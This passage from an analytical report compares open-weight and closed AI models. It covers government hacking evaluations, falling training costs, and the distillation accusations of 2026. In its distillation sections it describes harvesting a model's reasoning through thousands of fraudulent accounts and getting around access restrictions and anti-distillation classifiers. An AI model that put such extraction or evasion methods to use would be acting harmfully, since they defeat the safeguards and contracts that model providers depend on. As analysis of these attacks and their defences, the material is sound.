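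Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open models, object that most of this gap comes from three of the nine tests: the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest, PortBench is private to CAISI, and CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

They have a point about the influence of those tests. CAISI gave each of the five fields equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each, and PortBench was one of two in software, so these three account for half the total weight of the nine tests. But CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which answers the suspicion that it picked the ones where V4 Pro did badly, and it used the same scoring rule for every model on ARC-AGI-2. Four of the other six tests could hardly have shown a gap, because all three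 models in the table scored 90% or more on them. The three disputed tests dominate largely because they are still hard enough to separate strong models. The direction of CAISI's finding is therefore fairly convincing, but the figure of eight months is much less so, because another choice of hard tests could shift it considerably.

Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI drew out each model's ability. CAISI gave all the models the same simple setup: a command line, a program that lets the model take one action after another, and a fixed budget of tokens. But developers now train models to work inside a particular harness (software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that lets a model edit files and run programs). Brand, who wrote most of the piece, wants testers to use the harness that suits each model best, with prompts written to match.

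CAISI used a uniform setup so that the results would be comparable. It also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely. That check can't show how V4 Pro would do on long tasks in a better harness. But CAISI also tested the closed models without their usual harnesses, so it is unclear whether the objection means the eight-month estimate is too long or too short. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

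Small choices in test setup affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai that specified how to lay out the answers. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

### Hacking ability

Government testers pay particular attention to hacking because the lag gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses with a closed model before attackers get an open model of the same strength.

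AISI estimated in July, based on GLM-5.2, that open models trailed by four to seven months in hacking. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) used a hacking version of Epoch's index and found that the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months. That lag is longer than Epoch's earlier average across all abilities. Open models also trailed by more than that average on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, where they were about seven months behind in September, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

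Measuring a model's lag in months can hide how much it is unable to do. Kimi K3, from July 2026, looked strong on general measures. Raschka put it 95 days behind when its weights came out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, scored it above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a set of coding, research and office tasks. They still preferred Fable for their own work.

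In July, before Kimi K3's weights were released, AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

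On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public could not have got these results from those models. They also called the assessment preliminary because Kimi K3's overall hacking score was based on ExploitBench alone.

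In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate of the gap whether open models would repeat them. But by December it had found that the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Kimi's weights were published. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the gap as broadly unchanged since July.

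### Models the labs have not released

All these calculations measure the lag from the date a closed model becomes available, but its developer has had it for longer. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch says its own estimate may be too short, partly because the leading labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or business reasons.

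Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, if training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding those 114 days to a four-month lag nearly doubles it. Open developers also hold finished models for a while, as Moonshot did with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

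The best date to measure the lag from depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to publish a model it has just trained should count from the end of training, because its head start has already begun. Defenders who can only use models on sale should count from the public release date.

### Is the gap closing?

Published estimates disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Ihle found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. yaroslavvb found that it peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since shrunk to between two and three and a half months. One trend starts just before R1's release and the other just after it, so their starting points may explain some of the disagreement. Brand and Lambert cite figures from Epoch's index, in which the gap has varied between three and seven months since R1.

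Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, because they think a single trend line is the wrong way to look at the gap. Each period starts when a closed lab finds a new way to make models more useful and moves ahead, and then the other labs work out what it did. The second period began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned at length before answering. An updated DeepSeek-R1 matched it 8.5 months later. The third began with models that carry out long tasks on a computer. On the new benchmarks, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

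They conclude that open models take half as long to catch up in each new period. Three periods are little evidence for such a rule, and the latest figure depends on which closed model is the starting point. The idea that the gap resets has better support, since it also fits AISI's experience with the hacking jump of April 2026.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suggests one reason for the pattern. Developers need automatically scored practice tasks to teach a model a new kind of work. The leading US labs pay enormous sums for these tasks, and their followers, many of them Chinese, buy similar sets later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks these later purchases explain more of the catching up than training on closed models' outputs does. The approach works well for coding, where plenty of material is public. He expects open models to struggle more as the labs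 move on to accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are private, though he concedes there is very little evidence on those fields so far.

The best closed models also keep improving. Claude Fable 5.1, which Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched on Raschka's measure, scored 166 on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On 11 November, a week after Kimi's weights came out, a later issue of *The Epoch Brief* reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That 8-point gain is as large as the average gap between open and closed models that Epoch had measured in the spring.

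## Why matching last year's model keeps getting cheaper

Developers of open models can follow the leaders within months partly because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year, so they can spend less than the leaders did. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

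The cost falls for several reasons. The amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Better algorithms and training data let a model learn more from the same amount of computation. When labs publish their methods, newcomers can copy settings that others paid to find, as EleutherAI did with GPT-3's.

Researchers often describe the trend by a halving time *h*, the number of months in which the cost falls by half:

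cost after *t* months = first cost × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

GPT-3 needed about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, it halves three times in two years, falling to one eighth, or 4 × 10^22 FLOP. The cost in dollars falls faster because chips improve too. If the price of arithmetic halves every 24 months, the two rates add up (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6) to a halving time of six months, and the cost after two years is one sixteenth. Cottier's figure of $12 million for GPT-3's final training run would become $750,000. Pilz and colleagues mention that the company Mosaic reported matching GPT-3 after two years for a tenth of the price, which is fairly close to this estimate.

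The formula describes what the best known methods allow, but teams replicating a model do not always use those methods. Meta, for example, copied most of GPT-3's settings for OPT-175B and so missed much of the possible saving.

### How long the halving time is

The figure of eight months comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's size, amount of training text, publication date and loss on standard passages. They then fitted an equation of the form

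loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. They let every parameter and token count for more with each passing year, and estimated how fast that bonus had to grow to fit the data. The compute needed for a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over two years, that interval runs from about a third of the original compute to a fortieth.

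Most newer estimates are faster. Epoch AI used its capabilities index to estimate that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. That is more relevant to a developer trying to catch up, but the headline figure depends on the author's subjective weights for different levels, and the median across levels is much lower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year once fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are included. The estimate in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), based on small models trained using only public methods and data, is at the slow end.

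| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57-fold | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | About 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, median across levels | 16-fold | 3 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | About 60-fold | 2 months |

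Ho acknowledges that the evidence is weak. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for the benchmarks to show long trends. Some trend lines are based on only a few models, and one implies a 30,000-fold gain in a year. His own 2024 paper assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic has argued that correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Still, different approaches show that the training compute needed to match a given level of performance falls several-fold a year. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far better on MMLU, a broad exam, which works out to a similar gain of two- to fivefold a year.

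### Better data

Much of this trend, usually called algorithmic progress, may come from the training text. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 dataset resembled the one used to train GPT-2. The 2025 dataset drew on far more of the web, and its makers had trained a classifier to pick the text most likely to improve a model.

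These models were very small and had little capacity to spare for bad text, so data quality may matter less for large ones. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was to stop very large training runs from breaking down, an effect their experiment could not measure. But Beren Millidge had reached a similar conclusion about data a year earlier in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), pointing to the industry's shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and synthetic text. Some of that text comes from other models, so distillation accounts for part of the measured gain.

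How much followers gain from improved data depends on whether the data are public. Anyone can download the datasets Patel and Han used, but the practice tasks that leading labs buy for reinforcement learning reach followers later, if at all.

### The leaders benefit too

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that developers get better performance from a given budget, even the largest.

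Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run, a follower can afford $10 million, and training efficiency improves tenfold a year. In two years, the follower can train a model as good as the leader's current one. But by then the leader's $1 billion buys what $100 billion would buy today, so the leader is as far ahead in compute as before.

In practice, leaders also raise their budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, growth of about fourfold a year. If the leader in the example quadrupled its spending in a year, it would then be spending 400 times as much as the follower, and the follower would need 2.6 years instead of two to match its newest model.

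In practice, open models lag by much less than that because the companies that publish them are not small. One well-funded developer can close most of the gap and then release its model for everyone else to use.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Training compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models, and the compute behind the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold. Over the same period, the least compute any major developer used to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold. Some developers also use compute far more efficiently than others, by up to 61 times among smaller models. An outsider who lacks these developers' private techniques will not get the full saving.

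Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest spenders will usually discover a dangerous capability first, and that others will follow. How much harm society can prevent depends heavily on how it uses the time before others catch up. Their account supports step 1 of the argument for publishing weights in the long run, but not step 3.

### Gains that need scale

Small developers may benefit less from better algorithms than the averages suggest. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade. To find out which inventions produced that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed modern features from a small transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most features improved efficiency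 by less than a factor of two. Even after adding published estimates for changes they had not tested, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

They then compared transformers with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Its advantage kept growing with scale, so developers with large budgets gained more from switching. Extending their measurements to 2023 budgets gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold, mostly from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training text. For someone training with 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold expected from better chips.

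*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this result as conclusive. That seems too strong, since the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP and the extrapolation goes about five orders of magnitude further. Ho gives the result considerable weight but does not want to rely too heavily on one paper.

If it is right, it mostly affects hobbyists and university groups. Thinking Machines trained Inkling with roughly 10^25 FLOP, a billion times the small budget in that comparison, so companies like it already get the benefit of transformers. Only a new method that helps only at still larger scales would shut them out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP.

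The shortage of chips is a more immediate obstacle. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The biggest data-centre companies are on course to spend $770 billion this year and over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Cheaper computation doesn't help much if a developer cannot get enough chips, and export controls make them even harder for Chinese companies to get.

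### Do small developers catch up in the end?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they do, because each extra unit of compute improves a model by less than the one before. They imagine a leader and a "meek" developer who both start with $1,000. The meek developer's budget never grows. The leader's grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from better algorithms (2.8-fold a year) and better chips (1.4-fold), so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. Using their scaling law, the difference in loss after *t* years is

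gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)).

The gap widens to a peak of about 0.20 after 3.3 years. After ten years it has shrunk to 0.09, even though the leader is then spending about $340 million and the other $1,000. After 20 years it is 0.01. The leader's budget would by then be an unrealistic $110 trillion or so, but a leader that stopped increasing its spending sooner would lose its advantage faster.

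The real data only partly fit this. Among models sold at a fixed low price, the best rapidly approached the MMLU-Pro scores of the best models overall. Among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap seemed to stay constant or even grow.

The gap in loss may also shrink while a large gap remains in what the models can do. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

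The length of task a model can finish has no such limit. Suppose a task consists of independent steps, and the model fails at each with probability ε. It has an even chance of completing about 0.69/ε steps in a row. That is about 69 steps for a model that fails 1% of the time and 693 for one that fails 0.1% of the time, although their scores on single steps, 99% and 99.9%, look nearly the same. This may partly explain why AISI found open models further behind on its long simulated attack than on short hacking tasks.

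Whether small developers catch up depends on the use. Any cheap phone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program makes no difference to someone who only wants to win against people. Fogelson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to misuse. If the harm comes from crossing a fixed threshold, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, many developers will eventually be able to train a model that crosses it. But if the harm depends on outpacing an active defender, the better-funded side may keep its lead. They add that convergence could take a long time, and that frontier models may pull further ahead first.

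### The hardware needed to run a model

Most people who use an open model never train one, so the cost of running it matters more to them. That cost is falling quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. Part of that drop came from cheaper chips and competition between sellers. With those effects removed, better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for the threefold figure.

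In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. In July 2025 LG's EXAONE 4.0, one of the models in Epoch's data, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored one point higher the previous December. EXAONE's 32 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes at half a byte each, and the card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The finding is also more than a year old and predates the long computer tasks now used to compare the newest models.

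The strongest open models are far too big for a single gaming card. Holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of quantized weights would take 44 gaming cards, or at least eight data-centre chips with about 190 gigabytes of memory each. Those chips cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. The text the model is working on takes up additional memory.

A hosting company can spread that expense over thousands of customers, but someone who wants to run Kimi K3 where no company can monitor the use has to buy or rent all the machines, or settle for a smaller, weaker model.

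## Training on another model's outputs

In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. Engineers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Unlike cheaper training, which helps leading labs as much as their followers, distillation mainly helps the followers, because it lets them get training data from the leaders' models.

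### How distillation works

The developer assembles prompts, such as maths problems, programming tasks or everyday questions. It can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many of each, as the think tank CNAS (2026) explains. A program sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any worked reasoning. The developer then filters the answers. It can compare a maths answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or have another model grade an essay. It then fine-tunes the student on the answers that passed.

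The term originally meant something narrower. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a student to match all the probabilities that the teacher computed. For a language model, the loss at each position is then

loss = −Σ *q*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*),

where *q* is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *p* is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the next word names an illness, and the teacher gives "flu" 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "asthma" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is 1.02, and it falls as the student's figures approach the teacher's.

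With sampled text, the training program has only the word the teacher wrote. If that word was "flu", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the example doesn't show that the teacher gave "cold" half the probability of "flu". Over many samples the two methods push the student in the same direction, but sampled text takes more examples. Closed services rarely reveal the full probabilities, so their customers usually have to use text. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for the method most people now call distillation.

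Distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the student does not have to find the solutions itself. A student with 32 billion parameters that solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each has to generate about five million tokens per success, which takes 2 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^6), or 3.2 × 10^17, FLOP. Training on one correct solution from a teacher takes 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × 5,000, or about 10^15 FLOP, some 330 times less. The teacher has to generate that solution, but a strong teacher may need only an attempt or two. Distillation also corrects the student at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one score for the whole attempt.

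### Imitating style and imitating reasoning

In March 2023, soon after LLaMA leaked, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheap distillation could be. The Stanford University team started with 175 human-written tasks and had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 more, with answers, for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the results in three hours, for less than $100 of rented computing. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

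That comparison was small, and Alpaca made confident mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) tested the approach more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70% of the imitation models' answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's, but tests of knowledge and coding showed little or no improvement. The models had learned ChatGPT's fluent, well-organised style, and raters who did not check the facts mistook it for ability.

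Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before fine-tuning and 15% after training on a broad mix of ChatGPT conversations. It scored 27% after training on 6,000 similar questions with ChatGPT's answers, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

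DeepSeek's results in January 2025 looked very different. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model, R1, and then fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these contained worked reasoning, which DeepSeek had filtered to remove wrong answers and messy text. The table gives scores for R1 and the four fine-tuned Qwen models on AIME, an American school mathematics competition; MATH, a set of other competition problems; and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The last row gives scores for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning instead.

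| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

On all three tests, the 32-billion-parameter student beat the model that developed its reasoning without a teacher, by over 25 points on AIME. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the student's training text at about 4 billion tokens. One training pass over that text takes roughly 8 × 10^20 FLOP for a model of that size, about a five-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for training R1. The essay also states that the students had access to R1's full output probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary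 fine-tuning on sampled text. That method requires only the teacher's written reasoning, so anyone who can obtain it can do the same.

R1's students gained much more than ChatGPT's imitators partly because they started from much better base models. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, while Meta had used about one trillion for the smaller LLaMA models. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as R1 itself. The R1 examples also spelled out each step, so a student could imitate the method as well as the answer, and they contained over 25 times as many tokens as the largest ChatGPT set.

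The tests differed as well. A model can do well at competition maths by learning a good procedure, but fine-tuning adds few facts that it missed in pretraining. Consistent with this, the smallest student still solved 84% of the MATH problems but scored only 34% on GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test where guessing would score 25%. The Berkeley and DeepSeek experiments varied too many things at once to show which difference mattered most. Together they suggest that distillation is good at teaching a model to use knowledge it already has but poor at adding new knowledge.

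### The accusations of 2026

Distillation is routine when the teacher model's owner agrees to it. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and some sell customers tools for doing the same. *Adversarial Distillation*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses "adversarial" only for unauthorised copying. The leading US companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs, so Toner describes such copying as a breach of contract.

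OpenAI first accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs when R1 came out. In February 2026, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Maldonado's *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that in September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using more than 3,500 accounts to collect over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

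Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives a rough idea of how much text each campaign could have produced:

| Company accused | Alleged exchanges | Tokens, on Lambert's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

These totals probably overstate the useful text, since software that works through a long task resends much of the same material with each request.

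Anthropic attributed the February campaigns with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and reports from other companies. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It alleges that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

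The US government made its own accusation in the summer. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had improved Kimi K3 by training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable, and had access to Nvidia chips covered by US export controls (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The timing limits how much Fable could have contributed, because Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Moonshot had K3 ready for testing in July. Moonshot could have trained on outputs from earlier Claude models for much longer.

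Much less is on record from the accused companies. Anthropic's February post includes no response from any of the three, and The Decoder's article has none from Moonshot. DeepSeek did answer the original accusation about R1 when the journal Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025, denying that it had trained the model on reasoning text from OpenAI. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which could have passed on some of those models' abilities indirectly.

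Others object to the accusers' position. *Distilling the arguments down* recalls that people mocked OpenAI's complaint in 2025 because OpenAI had itself trained on other people's writing without asking them. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert points out that American developers distil rivals' models too. When Elon Musk was asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, he answered "Partly." Nvidia distilled its Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight ones. Lambert would call the fake accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning "abuse", and keep "distillation" for the ordinary technique. That distinction seems right because the two call for different remedies, and a company can try to stop fraud on its service without treating every model trained on another's outputs as stolen.

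### Defences and their costs

Anthropic's defences against distillation concentrate on Claude's reasoning, which is more useful than its final answers for training another model. The Chinese journalist Xu Chao describes an Anthropic experiment on this in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student model scored 80.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% when trained on summaries of that reasoning.

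Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as measuring this in reasoning tokens, so the figure does not show that distillers collected fewer ordinary answers. It also covers only the extraction that Anthropic detects.

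Claude's service sends its reasoning to customers' software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next message. Under a new defence called "preserved thinking", the service then checks that the earlier conversation has not changed. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to accounts opened since 31 August on several recent models, and to every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Developers may have to rewrite legitimate programs that edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation. They can have the service drop the reasoning instead, but the model may then generate many more tokens, which the customer pays for.

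Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that look for and block attempts to extract reasoning. Xu reports that they wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying face tighter limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests, so customers pay even when a legitimate request is blocked by mistake. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. The company says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It also warns that distillers can switch to a less protected rival, which weakens each company's incentive to bear these costs alone.

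OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a similar mix of safeguards and account bans. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that, in the company's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Hiding the reasoning from distillers also hides it from customers, who O'Shei argues need to see it because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

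Another approach makes the text itself less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks its words, so that its answers stay correct but a student learns less from them. In a talk on the method, one of the researchers reported that on maths problems, with the teacher's accuracy held at 80%, the student's fell from 62% to about 45%. The teacher's reasoning stayed mostly sensible, apart from odd fragments such as computer code in a problem about schoolchildren's money. The student still learned something, however, and *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) found that students improved even when a closed teacher's full reasoning was hidden. These defences therefore make distillation harder but don't prevent it, as long as the company sells access to the model.

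### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage of computing, and guesses that it probably can't. The evidence he found suggests that distillation reduces the computing needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may be several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. For narrow skills such as competition maths, distillation can reduce the computing needed by much more.

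Ho admits this evidence is patchy, and one example measures training tokens while the other measures parameters. He also warns that distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. That would fit DeepSeek V4 Pro's weak results on CAISI's private tests, although other kinds of benchmark-focused training would have the same effect.

A lab that uses distillation also still has to do much of the work itself. Lambert explains that in reinforcement learning the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing, though a teacher model can write the tasks or grade the results. Copying Claude's answers could not have replaced the reinforcement learning behind Cognition's SWE-2, for example. Its base model, Kimi K3, had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for coding when Cognition, an American company, adopted it. *Introducing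 SWE-2* (2026) reports that a further round added five or six points on many benchmarks.

Estimates of how much distillation helps differ. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website in July that distillation cannot bring China level with the United States but can bring it within a few months. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Amodei uses this claim to argue for tighter chip controls. Lambert, who has helped build open models with distilled data, doubted in February that distillation was crucial. He thought DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, but that the text Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected could meaningfully improve a model's later training. He was writing before the accusation against Alibaba, which involves about nine times as many exchanges as the other three combined.

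Distillation might also explain why Kimi K3 did worse on hacking tests than on general ones. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so text collected from Claude would contain few examples of advanced hacking. Testing this hypothesis would require K3's training data. The case of Z.ai counts somewhat against it. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling hacking ability from leading US models. If that is true, the filters let through a lot of hacking material, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored below K3. Another possible cause is that open models generally have trouble with long tasks.

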